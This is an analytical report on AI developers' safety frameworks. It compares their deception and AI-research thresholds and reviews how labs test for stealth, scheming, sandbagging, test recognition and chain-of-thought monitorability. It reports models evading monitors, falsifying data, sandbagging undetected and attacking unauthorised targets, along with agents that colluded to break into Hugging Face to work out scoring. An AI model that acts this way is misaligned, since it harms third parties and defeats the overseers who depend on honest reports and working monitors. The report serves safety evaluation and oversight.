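| What crossing requires | Acceptable risk before going ahead | Safeguards before deployment or further development | Review and mitigation, or a pause | Safeguards before public release | Stronger safeguards at yellow, suspension at red | A decision on whether the risk is acceptable |

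Three of the five developers' frameworks in the table lack a deception threshold, while only xAI's lacks a published threshold for AI research. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI each have both thresholds in some form.

AI research thresholds are also more likely than deception thresholds to include numbers. Meta uses two hours and six months, Anthropic a doubling, and OpenAI a factor of five, while Microsoft counts hours at its lower levels of autonomy. For deception, the only current figures among the seven companies are Meta's examples, which limit a tendency rather than a capability. None of the seven states in numbers how well a model must evade oversight to reach a threshold. Outside reviewers have found a wider shortage of firm limits. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The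 Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that updated frameworks, including Meta's and xAI's, sometimes still lacked quantitative thresholds.

Part of the difference probably comes from the abilities themselves. Developers can measure research in hours, wages or the pace of progress, but any score for evasion depends on the monitors in place.

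## How deception thresholds are tested

Developers measure more than how well a model deceives, because any evasion score depends on the monitor. Ability tests measure whether a model can deceive when instructed to. Propensity tests measure whether it deceives unasked when given the opportunity. Safeguard tests measure how often a monitor catches misbehaviour. Google DeepMind's stealth threshold depends on ability, while Anthropic's risk ratings also draw on propensity and safeguards. OpenAI publishes results from all three kinds of test.

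### Google DeepMind's sixteen challenges

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published five challenges for stealth and eleven for situational awareness. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an example of each.

In the stealth example, the model works as a customer support agent and must resolve as many tickets as possible while following certain rules. It could work faster by breaking the rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and deducts points for them. To get the highest score, the model has to understand how the checks work. In the situational awareness example, a setting limits how much the model can write at once, and the task requires a longer answer. The model can succeed only by noticing the limit and changing the setting.

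Both are ability tests. The tester supplies the goal, so a success is not evidence that the model would deceive anyone unasked.

Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro 50 attempts, using software that prompted it to reason step by step and reflect on its work. The model solved 3 of the 11 awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges, though the company's report mentions five stealth challenges in one place and four in others without explaining the difference. The results were broadly similar to those of the Gemini 2.5 models, but Gemini 3 Pro did clearly better on two awareness challenges and much worse on one stealth challenge. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, the predecessor of today's stealth TCL.

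The company did not say how many successes would have changed that conclusion. There were only four stealth challenges, so one more success would have doubled the score from 25% to 50%, and readers could not have told whether that mattered. The same report does have an alert threshold for cyberattacks, and Gemini 3 Pro passed it by solving 11 of 12 hard challenges.

### How failing the challenges supports a safety argument

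Phuong and colleagues argued that a misaligned model can cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions only if it has both basic situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans. If tests show that a model lacks either, it can't cause severe harm in these ways, so nobody has to prove that its goals are good.

For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months examining Google DeepMind's argument as applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro. They doubted that severe harm requires as much stealth as the argument assumes, and that the tests show the model lacks that level of stealth.

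Google DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers responded with two accidents in which ordinary controls failed to stop a bad change that no one was trying to hide. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

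Knight Capital's loss is below the $1 billion the reviewers used to define severe harm, but CrowdStrike's is well above it. The example is a good reason to doubt that a model with access to an important system would need exceptional stealth. It is less relevant to slow sabotage, such as corrupting a research programme over many months, because the model would have to avoid discovery the whole time.

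Barrett and colleagues judged the test results by asking whether such results would be more likely if Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities than if it had them. They found moderate evidence that the model could not reliably do these tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the stealth and awareness that matter in real use. The awareness challenges covered a narrow range of behaviour, and the stealth challenges overlapped more than one would expect from their number. In deployment, a model might also have tools and accumulated context that the tests did not provide.

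The reviewers judged the argument by the standard for deploying a safety-critical system, although they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it to make such a decision or meant it as exploratory research. Their objections matter less if it was only research. But the argument would be even weaker evidence about the present TCL, which concerns less severe harm and stealth against basic oversight that a model could get past even if it fell well short of the most skilled humans.

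### From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon

Outside testers also found that Gemini 3 Pro's propensity to deceive was "substantial" in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind replied that severe harm was still very unlikely because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. Since April 2026, the framework has also allowed a low propensity to deceive to offset a high ability.

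Each argument is sound, because a model would need both the ability and the tendency to do this kind of harm. But both measurements can fail at once, because a model that was hiding its abilities would probably hide its tendencies as well.

The company also assessed whether the model's chain of thought was readable, which is a safeguard because a monitor needs readable reasoning. By its measures, 99.98% of transcripts appeared comprehensible and 99.85% appeared informative about the model's output. These figures do not measure whether a monitor would catch a model trying to hide something.

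A later propensity test used an automated auditor to generate simulated jobs. In one job, the model reviewed code changes that included an upgrade to a scheming-detection system, which a misaligned model would have a motive to weaken. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in around 2–3% of scenarios, and in up to 8% when the auditor acted as a red team. Gemini 3 models also produced notably more scheming-related reasoning than Gemini 2.5 models.

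In some runs, the testers gave the model a hidden goal, such as securing legal personhood for language models. Because the testers supplied the motive, misbehaviour in those runs is better evidence of how the model would behave if training had accidentally given it such a goal than of what it would do by itself.

The newest evidence comes from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). According to thezvi, Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier models, and its chain of thought is readable by default. It can often defeat chain-of-thought monitoring when it has an incentive to, but doing so makes it worse at hard tasks.

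That last result suggests that Argon has more than basic stealth, since a monitor that reads a model's reasoning is usually harder to beat than a simple activity log. But it is unclear from the company's summary whether Argon has reached the stealth TCL. thezvi also complained that he often couldn't tell what the report's scores meant. Publishing pass marks would partly solve this problem.

### Anthropic's sabotage risk ratings

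Anthropic combines its evidence into a judgement of the overall risk. Its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) claimed separately that its model had weak deception capabilities on complex tasks and that it had no consistent dangerous goals. Anthropic supported the first claim with three ability tests, including SHADE-Arena, which gives a model an ordinary task together with a secret harmful one. It supported the second with an audit of the model's behaviour, and it also described its monitoring and related safeguards.

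For both claims, Anthropic considered whether deception could have distorted the results. Its evidence included trials with "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a flaw. If auditors can find a planted flaw, they have some reason to trust the same methods on a model with no known flaw. That reason is weaker if real flaws are harder to find than planted ones.

In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage as "very low but not negligible". The report covered harm caused largely by the model and excluded cases in which deliberate human action plays a central role. The sabotage threshold Anthropic adopted two weeks later also covers a model that someone has deliberately directed towards sabotage, so the rating addressed only part of what the threshold includes.

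Later ratings rely heavily on comparisons between models. In May, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not exceed the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* quotes the company as saying that alignment risk remained "very low" but was higher than for models before Mythos Preview. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. The company found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. The rating quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* is almost identical to the one from May.

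Comparing models saves work, but any mistake about Mythos Preview or Fable 5 would carry over to the models that Anthropic compared with them. Anthropic's risk scale is also coarse. It called the risk "very low" for Opus 4.6 and kept that label after concluding that the risk had risen, so readers can't tell from the label how much it rose.

thezvi expects the risk to keep rising because models' capabilities are improving faster than the techniques for aligning them. He considers the lack of a disaster so far only modest evidence of safety. Anthropic's own comparison supports him on the direction, though not on how fast the risk is rising.

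Anthropic's risk rating reflects a model's tendencies and the safeguards around it as well as its capabilities, so Anthropic could correctly rate a model's risk as "very low" even if the model is over the sabotage threshold.

### What OpenAI measured in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and includes results from two outside evaluators, Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

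| Test | Kind of evidence | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows instructions about the form or content of its chain of thought (750 to 1,250 tokens long) | Ability | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Length of maths problem solved half the time without written reasoning (UK AISI) | Ability | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Tries to get around a warning or access restriction | Propensity | 64% | 19% |
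| Attacks an off-limits target planted in a very hard cybersecurity test | Propensity | 55.4% | 0% |
| Falsifies data labels in simulated research (Apollo) | Propensity | 36% | 0.17% |
| Serious misbehaviour flagged in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | Propensity | 73 flags | 34 flags |
| Deliberate wrong answers that a chain-of-thought monitor catches when the model has instructions to evade it | Safeguard | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

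Astra misbehaved less often than Sol in these tests but was better at controlling what its chain of thought revealed. OpenAI released Astra mainly because it misbehaved less, arguing that a model's alignment is the main protection against harm and that monitoring is an additional layer.

OpenAI uses the term monitorability for how well a monitor can work out what a model has done. It tests monitors that see only the chain of thought, only the model's actions and outputs, or everything. The score is the rate at which the monitor detects the behaviour in question, multiplied by the rate at which it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent. A monitor that catches 90% of runs with the behaviour and clears 80% of runs without it scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every run scores zero because it clears none of the runs without the behaviour.

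In tests that did not encourage evasion, Astra was less monitorable than Sol at most reasoning lengths, whether the monitor saw only the chain of thought or the full record. OpenAI attributes this mostly to Astra's shorter and less informative reasoning. Astra was more monitorable when the monitor saw only its actions, but some of that gain came from the monitor's mistakes about Sol, and some came from a test in which both models completed a prohibited task and Astra was worse at hiding it.

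When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, Astra's success depended a lot on what the monitor could see. In one sabotage test, Astra almost never evaded a specialised monitor that saw everything, and in another it never did. But it sometimes kept OpenAI's production monitoring from raising its highest-priority alert. Neither Astra nor Sol could secretly solve maths problems that required long written reasoning. OpenAI concludes that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that a model can do without such reasoning.

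UK AISI's estimate of what models can do without written reasoning grew more than eightfold from Sol to Astra, so that limit is less reassuring than it sounds. UK AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure. UK AISI did not test whether Astra could evade monitors.

Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a related fear among several safety experts about looped Transformers, which can do more computation before writing anything. They feared that other companies would copy and extend the technique until models' reasoning became completely opaque. They were less concerned about Astra itself. OpenAI is quite confident that the new architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought.

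The fall in monitorability also weakens the evidence that Astra misbehaves less than Sol. OpenAI identified misbehaviour in the simulated coding tasks by judging the chain of thought, which reveals less in Astra than in Sol. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour and 60% of Astra's, the true numbers would be about 91 and 57 cases, a fall of 38% instead of the reported 53%. The monitor would have to be less than half as good at catching Astra's misbehaviour to cancel the improvement entirely. Some real improvement therefore seems likely, especially since Astra also did better in tests that did not depend on reading its reasoning.

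When monitors could see only Astra's reasoning, its results came close to the skill at evasion described in Tier 2 of OpenAI's governance framework, but not when they could see everything.

OpenAI has promised that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It has not said what the limit is. Publishing a number would give OpenAI something close to a deception threshold based on the strength of its safeguards.

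### When a model recognises the test

Astra's reasoning often includes statements that it may be in a test. Apollo found such statements in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

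OpenAI tried to measure how much recognising a test affected the models' behaviour in its simulated coding tasks, where Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of runs and Sol in 2.8%. After OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. These mentions therefore do not explain Astra's better behaviour. But the check does not cover any recognition that Astra left unwritten, and Astra writes down less of its reasoning than Sol.

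Recognising a test usually makes a model behave better. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* found this to be typical in the Gemini propensity tests but noted that recognition could also lead to misbehaviour. thezvi quotes Argon's reasoning about a chance to tamper with a compiler, which cited the risk of becoming "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". Argon behaved well in that case, but this reason may not apply when no researchers are watching.

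In UK AISI's simulations, Astra carried out attacks on outside targets and often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be fake. If it attacks only when it correctly judges the environment to be fake, the result is much weaker evidence about its behavior in real use. But other developers' models have wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before going beyond their instructions, so a model could also do real damage by mistaking a real environment for a test.

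When a model recognises that it is being tested, reassuring results are less trustworthy. Recognising a test is also a form of situational awareness, so it is evidence that the model is closer to a deception threshold.

### When a model underperforms on purpose

Google DeepMind's safety argument uses a model's failure on an ability test as evidence, and sandbagging weakens that evidence. In a hypothetical example, models without a stealth ability fail a test 95% of the time, while models that have it and do their best fail 10% of the time. A model without the ability is then 9.5 times as likely to fail as a model with it, so a failure is strong evidence that the ability is absent. If half of the models with the ability failed on purpose, the failure rate for all models with the ability would rise to 55% (half of 10% plus half of 100%), and the ratio would drop to about 1.7.

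Barrett and colleagues objected that Google DeepMind had not proved that Gemini 2.5 Pro wasn't sandbagging. No available test could prove that, but the objection is fair. The safety argument is supposed to hold for a model with bad goals, and such a model would have a motive to fail tests on purpose.

OpenAI's results show that sandbagging can be hard to detect. When testers told Astra and Sol to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, both reduced their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring caught almost none of this in either model. On a software test, it caught less than half of Astra's sandbagging, and only 2.1% when testers had also told Astra to evade detection. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

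These tests measured whether Astra can sandbag when asked, not whether it does so unasked. They show that a lack of alerts is poor evidence that Astra isn't sandbagging. Sabotage would probably be easier for a monitor to detect, because an attack leaves suspicious actions in the record, while a deliberate wrong answer looks like an honest mistake.

A model could also sandbag a test of monitorability. Astra became less monitorable when OpenAI told it to, but could not make itself more monitorable than usual. That rules out a model faking extra openness during the test, but a model could still reason normally during the test and reveal less afterwards.

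### When elicitation is weak

Testers can also underestimate an honest model by not drawing out its full abilities, for example by giving it too few attempts. If a model succeeds at a stealth task in 2% of attempts, testers have an 18% chance of seeing at least one success in ten attempts and a 64% chance in 50. Better tools, clearer instructions or extra training could also raise the 2% success rate.

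Anthropic admitted in its pilot report that it lacked high confidence in its elicitation of sabotage capabilities, which weakened its claim that the model was bad at deception. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was praising the company's tests of scheming and misalignment capabilities for their "strong elicitation".

Outside evaluators often have too little time for thorough elicitation. Apollo had three days with Astra and could read its chain of thought for two of them. UK AISI also had limited time and did not finish testing how well monitors work when Astra acts as an agent over many steps, the setting that matters most for sabotage.

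Weak elicitation is easier to fix than the other two problems, since more time and effort should help. But testers who try harder to get a model to show its stealth abilities may not succeed if the model is failing on purpose, and they may make the test easier for the model to recognise.

### What the Hugging Face incident adds

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 had joined the attack. The main motive seemed to be working out how the test was scored.

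The incident is evidence of propensity that doesn't depend on a simulation, because the target was real and no tester had asked for the attack. It is also evidence about safeguards. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. The incident is weaker evidence about stealth, because the agents could have gone unidentified for a week as much through weak monitoring as through skill at avoiding it. A single incident also isn't enough to estimate a rate of misbehaviour.

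The incident revealed behaviour that tests of one agent at a time can miss, and OpenAI has since built tests for it. On problems like those in the incident, Sol speculated about other agents and contacting them in 43% of sampled runs, compared with under 4% for Astra. In another test, the model comes across a message board containing instructions to act improperly. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%, while Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them.

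The incident also led to the test with the planted off-limits target. Astra never attacked that target, but OpenAI warns that this does not show the model would respect every boundary. UK AISI's simulations, based on recent cases of models attacking real open-source projects, support the warning. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly prohibited it.

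## How AI research thresholds are tested

Tests of AI research ability often have a clear result, such as whether a training program runs faster than before. It is harder to tell from such results whether a model has reached a threshold defined as replacing researchers or doubling the pace of progress.

Developers use four kinds of evidence. Task benchmarks measure how well a model does on problems with a clear score, usually within hours. In staff surveys, researchers report how much a model helps them and whether they think it could do their jobs. Usage records show how much work a company already gives to AI. Measures of pace show whether models are improving faster than before.

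OpenAI rates models for self-improvement largely on benchmarks. Anthropic relied on staff judgement after its benchmarks had become too easy for its models. It now also has to measure the pace of AI progress, because doubling that pace is one way to meet its threshold.

### Five tests of research engineering

OpenAI introduced its current tests with GPT-5.6 Sol. Models scored close to the maximum on Monorepo-Bench, one of the older tests, so it could no longer distinguish between them. Some problems in OPQA, another older test, were impossible to solve under the test conditions.

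| Test | What the model has to do | How OpenAI scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find the causes of real bugs in OpenAI's experiments | Share of tasks solved |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a kernel, a small program that has to run very fast, for OpenAI's own chips | Correct output, and speed relative to a reference |
| NanoGPT | Train a small language model to a set accuracy in less time, on one GPU | Share of the original training time saved |
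| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a small existing model through further training, with five hours on one GPU | Share of the gap to a tuned reference model closed |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine learning problems in the style of public competitions | Percentile rank among strong reference solutions |

The debugging test is the closest to daily research. It uses 41 bugs that took experienced OpenAI researchers hours or days to fix. It also has six tasks in which the model must rediscover misaligned behaviour or faulty training environments without being told what to look for, a skill that safety researchers need. OpenAI expects debugging to be an early sign of rising research ability, because it often requires a lot of searching but no new infrastructure.

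GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, which corresponds to 32 of 41 tasks, and OpenAI reported that this was below its cut-off for High. If the 41 bugs were a random sample of those OpenAI's researchers encounter, this score would be compatible with a true success rate of about 65% to 91%. With so few tasks, a different set of bugs could have changed the verdict, unless the cut-off is near the top of that range.

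The NanoGPT score is the percentage by which a model cuts training time, so the same gain in score represents a larger gain in speed at higher scores. A score of 50% means the model halved the training time, and 75% means it cut the time to a quarter. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which is about 3.6 times as fast as the starting program. Doubling that speed would add only about 14 points. Astra did better than Sol, but OpenAI notes that tuning a small training run doesn't demonstrate an ability to design and operate a very large one.

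PostTrainBench Lite caps scores at 1, the score for matching the reference model, so it can't measure how far a result exceeds the reference. For example, if the untrained model scores 30 on a maths test and the reference model scores 80, an agent that raises the score to 60 has closed 30 of the 50 points and earns 0.6. An agent that reaches 80 earns 1, as does one that reaches 95.

Some of these tests also depend on detecting cheating. In PostTrainBench, an AI judge gives zero to any attempt it classifies as cheating, such as training on the answers. A model that cheated undetected would get a score it hadn't earned, so the results depend a little on how well a model can deceive.

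### The first released model at High

The previous Astra model, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, did not reach the High threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, met the threshold and that GPT-6.2 Sol did not. The two GPT-6.2 models have the same ratings for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risks, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), so self-improvement is the only tracked category in which their ratings differ.

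OpenAI used the same five tests but divided them into an initial stage, with Debugging and KernelGen, and a secondary stage, with the other three. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi called the NanoGPT result "a huge jump" and took it as a sign of how quickly AI goes from not very helpful to very helpful once it is good enough at a task. He doubted that five tests could give a great picture of research ability, but thought them adequate when combined with what staff learn from using the model.

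The two models score very close together on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number. This makes their different ratings harder to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra may be better at research in particular, or a modest overall advantage may have been enough for it to reach the threshold.

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor. thezvi suspects that it held back on some of the biology tests, where outside evaluators disagreed about how much it had improved. If a model also held back on research tests, its low score could make it look safely below Critical when it wasn't, though this would no longer change GPT-6.2 Astra's High rating.

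OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first model at High that it has deployed externally, which leaves open whether an internal model got there earlier.

OpenAI associates this rating mostly with forms of sabotage. A model might alter test results, generate bad training data, or mislead researchers about an experiment. Such work could look ordinary and pass human review, then weaken the safety measures for later models. With the release, OpenAI expanded its monitoring for misalignment and strengthened the containment of training and testing, although its framework lists only security controls for High self-improvement.

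### Asking the people who might be replaced

Anthropic's tests reached their limits earlier, with Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Anthropic used two sets of internal research tasks, one of which included speeding up kernels, training a language model, writing a compiler for an unfamiliar design and teaching a simulated four-legged robot to move. Opus 4.5 was close to saturating most of these tests, so a high score could no longer show whether the model was near the threshold or well past it.

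Anthropic therefore also surveyed 18 employees, most of them among the heaviest users of its coding tool. None thought that Opus 4.5 could completely automate the job of a junior researcher, a standard close to the wording of AI R&D-4, the threshold then in force. Their median estimate was that the model doubled their productivity. The mean was above threefold because a few people gave much higher estimates.

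Heavy users are useful to survey because they know what the model can do with good instructions. If even they think it can't replace a colleague, less experienced users are unlikely to have seen it do so. But Anthropic surveyed only 18 people, and even if it had chosen them at random, a unanimous "no" would be compatible with about 15% of the staff saying "yes". The respondents also work for the company whose obligations depended on the answer.

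For its February 2026 report, Anthropic showed outside evaluators the survey questions and explained how it had followed up with participants, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Follow-up can improve a survey, since someone may answer "yes" while thinking of a junior researcher's coding, then change the answer when reminded that the job also involves a month of loosely defined work. But follow-up can also bias the survey if the company questions only the answers that would put a model over the threshold.

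That month, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision to release the model under its existing safeguards. But he thought the process behind the decision was breaking down and was not on track to be reliable for Opus 5.

By the time Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, its threshold concerned the whole research staff rather than a junior researcher. Anthropic judged Opus 5 about as capable at AI research as Claude Mythos 5 and "not close to substituting" for its scientists and engineers. This conclusion is safer than the earlier one because it takes less evidence to show that a model can't replace the whole staff. It is also less informative, since it would hold for a model that could replace half of them.

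Anthropic staff's estimates of their productivity have risen much faster than the company's verdicts have changed. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research staff about Claude Mythos Preview, and their median estimate was about four times their usual output, according to gentic.news. Later that year, employees gave METR a figure of about twelve times. These figures come from different groups who answered different questions, so they don't form a proper trend. They also depend on each person's guess about what they would have achieved without AI, which nobody observes.

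One of Anthropic's measures comes closer to testing judgement directly. It compares the next step a person chose in a real research session with the step a model would choose. The best model's choice was better in 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to gentic.news. Anthropic still considered people better at deciding which problems matter and when to give up on an approach. A model could choose good next steps and still fail to recognise that a project should end.

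### How much of the work AI does

Surveys measure opinion, so companies have started to measure the work AI does. In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. The estimated share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

That is a large change in six months, but the share doesn't directly measure how much faster work gets done. Suppose people do 99 units of work in a month and Claude leads 1. If Claude later leads 35 units while people still do 99, its share is 26%, but total output has grown by about a third. If people instead hand over work they used to do, Claude's share can reach 26% with no growth in output. Extra work may also be less valuable than existing work, since a company does its most promising experiments first.

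Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which let it classify far more than people could read. But a model might systematically overrate how much another Claude model had led. If the rater made the same error every month, the level would be wrong, but the rise would still be informative. If Anthropic upgraded the rater between February and August, part of the rise could come from the upgrade. Checking a random sample by hand would help settle this.

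In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI claims that it now has an automated research intern. It means a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set this goal a year earlier, and its next goal is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The most quoted figure in the announcement is the 3.1 agent-workdays that OpenAI's research organisation uses for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so a researcher who leaves four agents running for a full working day adds four agent-workdays, even if three of them produce nothing useful. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* correctly concludes that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

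By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by use, used more than $600 of computation a day at OpenAI's customer prices. One in ten used more than $7,000 a day. Over 250 working days, that would come to at least $150,000 and $1.75 million respectively. The research organisation clearly finds the agents useful, though OpenAI's actual costs may be well below its customer prices.

Evidence about how often agents succeed is more relevant to a threshold. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and counted only the tasks whose outcome it could establish. Between January and July, success rates generally rose for both easy and hard tasks. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning remained a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

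An intervention could be a one-line correction or an hour spent fixing the agent's work, and the implications are very different. An agent that saves seven hours of work and needs ten minutes of human attention is an excellent assistant, but it is not a replacement for a person, because someone still has to notice when it needs help.

### An intern and a mid-career engineer

OpenAI claimed to have its AI research intern three days after it had placed Astra below the High threshold. The two statements are consistent, because High means the equivalent of a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher, and such an engineer would probably need much less direction than an intern. Someone with ten years' experience can work out what a researcher needs from a vague request and recognise when the request was a mistake.

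Measured by volume of work alone, OpenAI had already passed the High threshold, since three agent-workdays per human workday is more than one assistant per researcher. The intern and the engineer differed in the quality of their work and the amount of supervision they needed. The five benchmarks measure the need for supervision poorly because they supply a clear goal and a score.

About ten weeks after the intern announcement, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High. People usually take years to go from intern to mid-career engineer. Fast progress may explain some of the difference, but a good part of it is probably that the two labels are closer together than they sound. An "intern" that can do several days of a skilled researcher's work is already well beyond most human interns, and a model could match an engineer's overall impact by being far better at some tasks while remaining worse at others.

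### Testing whether progress has doubled

To test whether the rate of progress has doubled, a developer has to put models from different dates on one scale, calculate how fast the scores rise, and compare the result with the earlier rate. A single benchmark rarely lasts long enough for this because models saturate it. Indexes such as Epoch's link many benchmarks, so that harder ones can still measure progress after models saturate the easier ones. Time horizons are another scale.

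Detecting a doubled rate of progress takes time as well as data. Suppose an index normally rises by 15 points a year, and each model's score could be off by about 2 points in either direction. Over three months, ordinary progress would add 3.75 points and doubled progress would add 7.5. That 3.75-point difference is not much larger than the uncertainty in the gap between two models' scores, which is about 2.8 points. Over a year, the difference would be 15 points, and the doubling would be obvious. Scoring more models would reduce the uncertainty sooner, but a company that releases a major model every few months has few to score.

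Anthropic looks for a sustained change, and in its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, it found no sustained twofold acceleration. One unusually good model can make a trend look twice as steep for a month or two, and requiring the change to last protects against that false alarm. The requirement also delays detection of a real doubling, which looks the same at the start.

Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on Epoch's index but has since drawn level, as thezvi points out, with Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra almost tied. Part of Anthropic's acceleration may therefore come from catching up, gaining resources and changing its focus. A company can improve quickly for a while by adopting methods that a rival has already found. METR's finding that training compute had not grown faster makes some other explanations less likely, but it doesn't rule this one out. Comparing Anthropic's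 acceleration with that of the leading score across all companies would help test this explanation.

OpenAI has proposed a different scale, perplexity, which could be combined with other tests as a shared basis for capability thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number means better prediction. If a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is about 10. OpenAI calls perplexity the closest approximation to a model's IQ and has published its own progress over time, although this information is commercially sensitive.

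Perplexity has no pass mark to reach, so it could give a longer and smoother record of progress than a series of benchmarks. Comparing companies, however, would require testing their models on the same text and keeping that text out of all training data. Perplexity also mainly reflects the first stage of training. Later reinforcement learning might make a model a much better researcher without improving its predictions of ordinary text, and the record would miss that progress. It would not show whether AI or people had caused an improvement, either.

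### An independent test of research ability

Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. An independent test by METR found less research ability than the internal figures might suggest.

METR compared the costs of people and agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a community competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR introduced the "expenditure horizon", the spending level beyond which an agent costs more than people for the same result. According to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, people had achieved speed-ups of roughly 1% at an estimated cost of $2,500 each. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 of computation. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved the speed by 1 to 1.5%. Their expenditure horizons were in the low thousands of dollars.

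At the human rate, $10,000 would buy about four improvements of 1%. The better agents were therefore good value for small sums, but spending more soon stopped helping. This suggests that they found the easier improvements and few others, though a different setup might have got more from them.

OpenAI's NanoGPT test poses a similar problem, but models make much larger gains on it, probably because they start from a weaker baseline. The best human solution beats OpenAI's baseline by a wide margin, while the speedrun's record already includes years of tricks. A model that knows those tricks can do very well on OpenAI's test without inventing anything. Work at an AI company's frontier is more like the speedrun, since its researchers have already made the obvious improvements. So I would not treat an 80% score on OpenAI's test as evidence of a large contribution to the speedrun.

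A shortage of ideas would be consistent with the companies' own evidence. OpenAI's agents do little high-level planning, and Anthropic still considers people better at choosing problems. But the better agents in METR's test ran on models older than GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the test is weak evidence about what the newest models can do.

### Why scores can rise while the pace does not

Faster coding speeds up only the coding part of research. Suppose a project takes a researcher 40 hours, with 20 spent coding, 10 checking results and 10 deciding what to do next. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 22 hours, which is about 1.8 times as fast overall. If a better model makes the coding twenty times as fast, the project takes 21 hours, so doubling the coding speed makes the researcher only about 5% faster. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take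 20 hours, half the original time.

This is Amdahl's law, a rule about computer programs that applies to any process with several steps. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how human code review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code. In the example, extra code might increase the 10 hours of checking and cancel some of the gain. A company could let AI do the reviewing too, but it would then have to trust the AI reviewer, and the ability to deceive would matter again.

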